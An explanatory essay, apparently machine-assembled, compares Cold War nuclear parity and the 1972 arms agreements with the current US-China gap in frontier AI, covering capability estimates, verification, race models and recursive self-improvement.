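# AI Capability Gaps and Great-Power Agreement: Is There an Equivalent of Cold War Parity?

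## What made agreement possible between nuclear rivals?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit long-range nuclear weapons, although they were still enemies and had little trust in each other. The usual explanation is that neither side was gaining from the race any longer, because each could destroy the other even if attacked first, and a few hundred more missiles on either side would not have changed that. Strategists and historians now ask whether anything similar could support an agreement between the United States and China on advanced artificial intelligence. An immediate problem with the comparison is that the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons before it signed, while China has not caught up in AI.

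Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States leads China in frontier AI. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, places China behind in advanced chips and in the performance of its best models, but not in electricity generation or in how fast it builds data centres.

### Second-strike capability

A nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive that attack. In the early Cold War both sides relied on bombers parked on airfields and on unprotected missiles, and a surprise attack might have destroyed most of them on the ground. Even a country with a very large arsenal could have little left to retaliate with, so it had a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons. Both superpowers therefore moved missiles into hardened underground silos and onto submarines that the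 other side could not reliably find. Strategists call the ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate second-strike capability. When both sides have it, each can do the other unacceptable harm even if the other attacks first. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, though Cold War writers more often called it mutual assured destruction.

Some invented figures show why extra weapons then gave little advantage. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in silos and 600 on submarines, half the submarines are at sea, and one incoming warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo. An attacker aims one warhead at every silo and also destroys the submarines in port. About 100 silo missiles survive, along with the 300 at sea. If the attacker builds a thousand more missiles and aims two warheads at every silo, about 10 silo missiles survive, along with the same 300 at sea. The thousand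 extra missiles have cut the retaliation from 400 missiles to 310, which is still far more than it takes to destroy the attacker's main cities. The defender could replace the lost missiles by sending six more submarines to sea with sixteen missiles each.

The attacker therefore spends a great deal for a small gain that the defender can cancel cheaply, and neither side has to rush to match what the other builds. So parity here means a rough balance in which neither side has an advantage it could use to compel the other, and it does not require equal numbers.

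### The agreements of 1972

The United States wanted talks before the Soviet Union did. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an article by the historian John Maurer, President Lyndon Johnson sought a joint limit on missile defences in the mid-1960s, but the Soviet government at first refused. It agreed only in 1968, near the end of Johnson's presidency. In Ferguson's view, the Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began under Richard Nixon, and on 26 May 1972 he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow.

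The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences because they could weaken a rival's second-strike capability. A defence that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few hundred missiles a rival could launch after being hit first. A country with such a defence could consider striking first, and its rival would have to build more missiles to be sure of getting through. The treaty therefore allowed each side only two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that neither side could join them into a national shield. New early-warning radars had to stand on the country's edge and face outwards. Both governments also gave up sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. According to the official American commentary,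 which accompanies the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America*, the purpose was to leave each country's retaliatory missiles able to penetrate the other's defences. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each.

The second agreement, the SALT I Interim Agreement, froze offensive missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) at roughly their existing numbers for five years. Those numbers were unequal, according to the official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021).

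| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines at signature | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling for launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling for modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet figures at signature include launchers still under construction. The first two rows combined give the Soviet Union 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710, a Soviet lead of more than a third. Either side could reach its submarine ceiling only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, without changing its total.

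Washington accepted the imbalance because it was ahead in other areas. The agreement counted launchers but did not limit bombers or warheads, and the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and strike separate targets. American officials explained the trade in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a briefing paper from the month of signature. The new Minuteman III missiles would raise the number of warheads on that force from about 1,100 to about 2,100, while the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers. The freeze therefore did not restrict American plans on land, and it halted a Soviet programme that was still growing. The officials were defending their own deal, and they admitted that the Soviet Union might never have meant to go higher. Still, the figures support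 the general point that parity in 1972 consisted of offsetting advantages, with more and heavier missiles on one side and more warheads on the other.

Many in Washington disliked the Interim Agreement's unequal limits. The American lead in warhead technology could fade, and once the Soviet Union had mastered multiple warheads, its larger missiles could carry more of them. At the urging of Senator Henry Jackson, Congress approved the agreement with a request that no future treaty hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that each side was allowed 2,400 delivery vehicles, now including heavy bombers, and 1,320 systems with multiple warheads. Those ceilings became the framework for SALT II, the 1979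 treaty. The naval treaties between the world wars had openly set unequal ratios, but the American political system would accept unequal limits on nuclear forces only once.

### Did parity cause the agreements?

The classic account of arms control starts from shared interest. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave what became its most widely used definition. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes them as basing arms control on the recognition that military relations between potential enemies also involve "mutual interest in the avoidance of a war that neither side wants". They added an interest in reducing the costs and risks of the competition, and in limiting the violence if war came anyway. Their definition does not include equality, and the United States was well ahead when they wrote it.

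The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why second-strike capability should make it easier for rivals to act on a shared interest in avoiding war. In what he called the security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm although neither wants a war. The dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and eases further when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Nuclear retaliation favours defence because an attacker cannot win anything worth the destruction that follows. Submarine missiles can also be told apart from weapons for a first strike. They can destroy cities in reply to an attack but are of little use for hunting other submarines, so one side can add more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. National missile defences and highly accurate land-based missiles make the dilemma worse, because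 they help a country strike first and survive. On this view, the agreements of 1972 limited much of what needed limiting. They all but ruled out national missile defences, froze the heaviest land-based missiles, and let both sides replace old silos with submarine launch tubes.

Historians using American archives have found much less interest in stability than this account suggests. Maurer (2022), in *Competitive Arms Control*, argues that a central purpose of the talks for American leaders was to steer the competition towards areas of American advantage. His earlier article traces the ABM Treaty through the Nixon administration. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed American electronics and computing would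 produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted twelve sites. In August 1969 the first phase of their programme passed the Senate only on the vice president's casting vote. They concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest and began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever level Congress allowed the United States.

When the Senate's mood seemed to improve, the American side changed course again. In 1971 the Defense Department insisted on four American missile defence sites to one Soviet site, and American negotiators pressed that demand for most of a year before falling back to two for one. The Soviet delegation held out for equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger finally accepted that Moscow would sign nothing else. The Pentagon kept the right to do research and to test at agreed ranges, and its allies in the White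 House insisted on a clause permitting withdrawal. Maurer concludes that the treaty succeeded because its American supporters had different time horizons: those who feared missile defences got limits at once, and those who wanted them got a chance to build them later.

Political scientist Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), a study of American policy from 1969 to 1979, argues that American leaders never treated the nuclear stalemate as settled, because they could always imagine a new technology that would break it in either side's favour. They kept competing for an edge that might give them leverage in a crisis. While Congress was cutting defence budgets, they also used arms control to shift the competition towards the quality of weapons, where the United States was strong. Mahnken, introducing the discussion in *Book Review Roundtable*, called the book an important contribution.

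*Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* (Perkovich, 2021), the main rebuttal, argues that Green has refuted a theory nobody held. Jervis and others said that nuclear superiority should bring little bargaining power once both sides can retaliate, but they did not say that governments would stop seeking it. Perkovich finds that the nuclear balance had almost no effect on the Vietnam peace talks, the 1973 Middle East war or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In October 1969, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, but in Perkovich's reading the Soviet leaders did not give way. He adds that the United States had an unusual reason to compete, since it had promised to protect its allies with its own nuclear weapons, and that one decade of rivalry between two countries is a narrow base for a general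 theory.

The archives show that Washington wanted an advantage, but not that it got one that mattered. Maurer's own account counts against a purely competitive reading of the outcome, because a year of American demands for a lopsided treaty ended in an equal one. Rough parity probably did more to determine the terms than to make the two sides want an agreement. American interest in an agreement owed much to a reluctant Congress. The evidence about Soviet motives is thinner, as Maurer acknowledges, so the claim that Moscow waited until it had caught up rests largely on timing. Parity was also not necessary for every agreement. In 1963 the two governments signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water while the United States was clearly superior.

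Ferguson accepts the Soviet pattern but draws the opposite lesson for China. He thinks Beijing needs to discuss limits now because it is behind and therefore exposed to a pre-emptive American move. It is harder to explain why the United States would want limits while it leads, and Ferguson looks for a reason in the strain on American finances and armed forces.

### Four conditions

The strongest version of the Cold War pattern required four conditions to hold at once. Anyone who proposes a substitute for parity in AI has to show how each would be met.

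1. Each side can hurt the other unacceptably, whatever happens first. Silos and submarines secured this in 1972. Nuclear weapons may still do it for China, whatever happens in AI, but that is a separate argument from any balance in AI itself.

2. Further advantage buys little. Multiple warheads put this under strain in the 1970s, because one missile carrying several of them could threaten several silos, and a first strike against land-based missiles began to look more rewarding. Submarines at sea kept the condition in place.

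3. Both sides can see this. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and not to hide its missiles from them. Silos and submarines are large and slow to build, so satellites could count them. The American delegation wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they would be hard to verify, and it failed. Beliefs matter here as much as satellites do. Jervis conceded that if either side thinks superiority counts, it will count in bargaining, since the side that thinks itself stronger will stand firmer.

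4. The balance lasts as long as the agreement. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. On 9 May 1972, before anyone had signed, the American delegation declared that a failure to agree fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be such an event. The negotiators also foresaw defences "based on other physical principles" and could promise only to discuss them. The treaty outlived the Soviet Union by a decade, and in June 2002, as NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, records, the United States withdrew from it.

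## How large is the US lead in AI, and who can check it?

In 1972 the American and Soviet governments could each count the other's missile silos by satellite. An AI lead is much harder to observe. Estimates from 2026 put China between almost level with the United States and nine months behind, and a calculation based on computing power alone would put it more than a year behind. A treaty that set different limits for the two countries would have to be based on some estimate of the gap, and at present each government can choose the one that suits it.

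### The main estimates

Most estimates rely on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks given to many AI models. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the countries by a public vote on models' answers. Two government bodies run their own tests: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, based its estimate on compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes the institute's results.

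| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Public votes between pairs of answers | 2.7 per cent behind |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | 8 months behind |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks | 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
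| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months behind |
| IFP, 2026 | Compute available to the leading companies | One sixteenth of the American total |

Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In early December 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on its index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so the gap was between seven and eight months. By this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it shrinks at once. The gap was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, credits the seven-month figure to Emberson and uses it as the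 starting assumption for designing a treaty.

CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for an American model of similar ability. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) found that the nearest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, meaning its odds of success on any given task were about 14 times better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the Beijing company's model with GPT-5.2 overall and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

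In the same month the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test required models to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control, meaning that they could run any code, in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

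### Why the estimates disagree

The Stanford figure looks small partly because it is a percentage of a score with no natural zero. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the Chinese score. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points higher, the same difference would be 1.6 per cent. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That helps a company choose a chatbot, but it does not measure how the two models compare on work that most voters never ask for. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

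The amount of progress a month represents also varies. In 2026 Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which include nearly all leading Chinese models. Since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight index points, or four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, also differ by eight points. The same capability gap can therefore equal four months or eight, depending on how fast the frontier is moving and whose releases are used to measure the time.

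The scores have wide margins of error too. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's best reasoning model of July 2025 a score of 145.3, with a range from 141.9 to 148.4. The American frontier rose by about seven points between April and November of that year, so the range for this one Chinese model is as wide as roughly six months of American progress. The margin is wider still for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability, because that estimate rests on a single benchmark.

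Some benchmarks no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. On three mathematics competitions in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96 and 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. On one of these competitions, GLM-5.2 scored slightly above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is far stronger on cyber tasks. The gap will therefore look small in an average weighted towards tests like these and large in one weighted towards long programming tasks or cyber attacks.

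A model can also do better on familiar tests than on new work. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may cause this if the student copies answers to common kinds of question without acquiring the skill behind them. Contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, may also cause it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, against 81 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished programming benchmark that CAISI built, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. The Decoder made the link to distillation in the headline of *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But an American model, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini, had a similar drop, from 73 per cent on the public test to 41 on the unpublished one. Part of the difference may be that PortBench is harder, so copying is a plausible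 but unproven explanation for the Chinese results.

Developers choose which test results to report. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 looks about two months behind. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, estimated a lag of eight months. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations) notes that DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of about three to six months, longer than its benchmarks suggest. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. Those results alone suggested a much closer contest than the cyber tests showed a week later.

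Epoch AI dates each model from its public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, and its author therefore adds about two months to the lead. This is a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check, and outsiders would be equally unable to see a Chinese model that a laboratory kept secret.

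The compute figure instead measures what companies could build. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found a US advantage of 16 to 1, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculated from past trends that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The lead in released models is only about half as long, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation. The ratio covers only the leading companies in each country, so it leaves out the armed forces, universities and everyone else with chips. Compute is more useful than benchmark scores in one respect, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run as well as how good its best model is.

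Having a strong model is also different from putting it to use. In written testimony to a US House committee, the Brookings Institution scholar Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers want AI for manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. The Chinese military has long wanted AI for attack and defence. A country seven months behind in models could be ahead in factories or drones, and none of the benchmarks in the table would measure that.

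Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, UK AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by July 2026. CAISI's May report showed the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, showed a steady gap over the same period, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and warned that tighter controls on chip rental and distillation could widen the gap to nine months. The best American model then led the best Chinese one by 65 points to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index,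 but the company had changed its method a few weeks earlier.

Evidence from independent testers is consistent with a US lead of roughly four to nine months in released models, and a larger lead on difficult and unfamiliar tasks than on standard ones. Measuring the lead more precisely will probably not get easier. Staff of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

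### How the dispute blocks a bargain

Suppose the two governments agreed to cap the compute that each may use to train AI, and to set the caps so that neither gained on the other. Washington could cite the IFP figure and ask for a ratio close to 16 to 1 in its favour, while Beijing could cite Stanford's 2.7 per cent and ask for equal caps. Both could honestly say they were relying on a published American estimate. Fudan University in Shanghai has already cited the Stanford figure as evidence that the gap has narrowed significantly. Finke notes that what signatories want from such a treaty may depend sensitively on the size of the gap.

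How long the United States could pause and stay ahead also depends on the size of its lead. If it stopped for six months while China closed the gap by one month per month, a four-month lead would be gone two months before the pause ended, and a nine-month lead would shrink to three. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first how far ahead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and Qian concludes that their policies imply the bigger the better. If so, a more accurate estimate would not settle whether the lead is large enough, because there is no agreed threshold to compare it with.

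Both countries also have reasons to overstate and to understate their positions. A leader can exaggerate the gap to demand a better ratio and claim that export controls are working, or play it down to ask for more money and less regulation. After Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States should not slow its companies with excessive rules. A follower that claims to have caught up can attract customers and demand equal terms, but it may also provoke tighter controls. It can avoid those controls by looking weak, but would then get a worse ratio. Disputes over distillation make the gap harder to measure. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and presenting the answers as its own. Beijing called the recent American accusations groundless. If they are true, Chinese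 models depend more on American ones than their scores suggest, and Washington will not accept those scores as a measure of what China could do alone.

To prove how capable its AI is, each side would have to reveal some of what it wants to protect. A government can show an inspector a missile without teaching him how to build one, but a company that let a rival's inspectors test its best model at length would give them outputs to train on. To prove that it had no better model, the company would have to open every data centre and explain what each was doing, and an inspector could still miss a model stored on a few disks.

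Even a friendly inspection can leave outsiders unable to check its findings. METR spent about 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the company's consent. Wu (2026), in *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for information and cut passages before publication. It removed estimates of algorithmic progress, analysis of specific bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR's researchers thought the cuts included most of the evidence that mattered for their conclusions, and that the public could not judge those conclusions independently without it. Chinese readers therefore learned that the leading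 company's models were improving faster and that it had withheld evidence.

Publishing a single number might reveal less. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its successive base models and proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks, and lower is better. The figure does not disclose how a model was built, and it is harder to inflate by training on popular benchmarks. But the number comes from OpenAI, and a rival government would want to know which models the company left out.

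### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Washington had a similar argument in the late 1950s about a Soviet lead in missiles, though the United States turned out to be ahead. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a committee under the lawyer Rowan Gaither warned President Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet missiles could soon threaten the American bomber force. Its secret report reached the newspapers within weeks. That December a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational missiles by about 1960 and 500 a few years later. Senator John Kennedy and other Democrats accused Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

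Several parties gained from the error. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe he had a large force, and in November 1959 he claimed that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave much higher estimates of Soviet numbers than the Army and Navy did. Eisenhower doubted the gap because U-2 spy planes had not found the launch sites that a large force would need. But the flights had photographed only part of the country, and he would not reveal them to defend himself. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, and the flights over its territory stopped.

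In August 1960 an American satellite in the Corona programme returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As more film came in, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles from 50–100 in June 1961 to 10–25 in September, which was still too high. By then the United States had several dozen such missiles, more on submarines, and a far larger bomber force. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American forces could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

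The false estimate had already changed American policy. Eisenhower had expanded the missile programmes after Sputnik, and in March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile. These decisions stood after the estimate was corrected. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which made up nearly all of the 1,054 land-based launchers that the 1972 agreement froze. Gilpatric's speech also revealed to Moscow that Washington knew how weak the Soviet Union was, and many historians count that among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba a year later. The satellites had a longer-term benefit, because the treaties of the 1970s relied on them.

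The AI race has no equivalent yet of the Corona spy satellites. Analysts can use satellite images to find a data centre and estimate its power supply, which helps with the compute ratio, but the images don't show the models inside. In 1961 analysts could rule out a large Soviet missile force once they had searched the places where it would have to be based. They can't rule out a secret model this way, because it needs no special site.

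### Would better knowledge make the race safer?

The missile gap suggests that ignorance leads to waste and overreaction, but its effects are more mixed in formal models of technology races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and if it chose safety s, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

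When every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the next team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The follower can always overtake by giving up enough safety, so the leader has to keep its safety low enough that overtaking is not worth the extra danger. If e is 1, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8 and 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2. In this model, the danger is greatest when both sides can see that they are nearly equal, whereas visible near-equality calmed the nuclear competition once each side could retaliate.

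Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger rises as teams learn more about their rivals and themselves. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of catastrophe.

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters less (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters less (μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
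| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters more (μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. But no government is that ignorant about its own companies, so the useful comparison for the United States and China is between the last two columns. Learning about the rival makes no difference to the danger in the first row, reduces it in the second and doubles it in the third.

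Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), change one important assumption by making the best-performing team more likely, but not certain, to win. A separate parameter, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead improves the odds. Teams again trade safety against performance, and a disaster harms everyone. The paper solves the model, partly by computer, for cases where nobody knows the teams' capabilities, where each team knows only its own, and where everyone knows them all. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because rivals who discover that they are far apart can be more cautious, while rivals who discover that they are close sacrifice safety for performance.

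On this account, whether a better estimate would help depends on what it would show. If ChinaTalk is right that the best American models are unreleased, full disclosure would reveal a larger gap than public figures indicate, and both models of the race suggest that this would usually lower the pressure to take risks. If China had a strong model in reserve, disclosure would show a closer race and might make it more reckless. Neither government can know in advance which it would learn.

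Both models also leave out much of what states do. In them, a follower who learns that it is far behind cannot steal the leader's model, threaten its data centres or go to war. The two sides also cannot make a deal, which is where an agreed estimate of the gap would be most useful, since governments that cannot agree on the gap will struggle to set a ratio. The risk in these models comes from rivals who learn that they are close and are then free to race. Two governments could reduce that risk by accepting temporary limits before they exchange information. A surprise in either direction would then change the terms they negotiate before it changed how fast they build.

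## Do AI leads grow or fade?

An agreement on AI would have to last for years, so both governments need to know where the gap is heading as well as how large it is today. The gap could widen if the leader uses its better AI and larger income to build the next generation faster, or narrow if the follower copies what the leader has already worked out. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of very advanced AI. In one, rivals invest and imitate until an early lead erodes, and the main uncertainty is how quickly. In the other, AI differs enough from earlier technologies that a leader could make its lead permanent.

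### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why such an explosion might not happen.

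Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises whenever developers find a way to train an equally able model with less compute. Each gain may make the next one harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, diminishing returns have been strong enough that companies needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady. AI adds another loop, because better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help to find better algorithms. If this loop is strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns, progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. With some simplifying assumptions, it happens when

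r × m × c > 1

Here r, the return to research, is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, while m is how much research effort increases as models improve, and c is how much model capability increases as algorithms improve. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. I estimate c at about 6.5 from the relation between compute and scores on Epoch AI's index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if m is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to make its developer's research about 15 per cent more productive.

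Nobody has measured m directly, so the paper estimates it from Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to only 9 per cent per point. Research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

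But the conclusion depends heavily on r. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, so the loop would already be sustaining itself on the engineers' own figure. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with a strengthening loop, but also with the company having bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect m to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

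Even if an intelligence explosion began, it could soon stop. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. However cheap that step becomes, the total cost never falls below half its original level, so training efficiency can at most double. A shortage of chips for experiments could have a similar effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds that each round of AI improving AI takes time, and growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds shorten rapidly towards zero.

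Some people inside the companies expect AI research to be fully automated soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discussed the consequences in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

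Money is also part of the loop, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of the money they spend from outside investors rather than customers. A Chinese company with patient investors could therefore keep buying chips without matching American sales. The ratio of American to Chinese compute may not grow either. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that export controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. It still concludes that the gap in compute is on track to stay the same size.

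### When would a lead be decisive?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals over the long term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a stronger version, an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leader in AI could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

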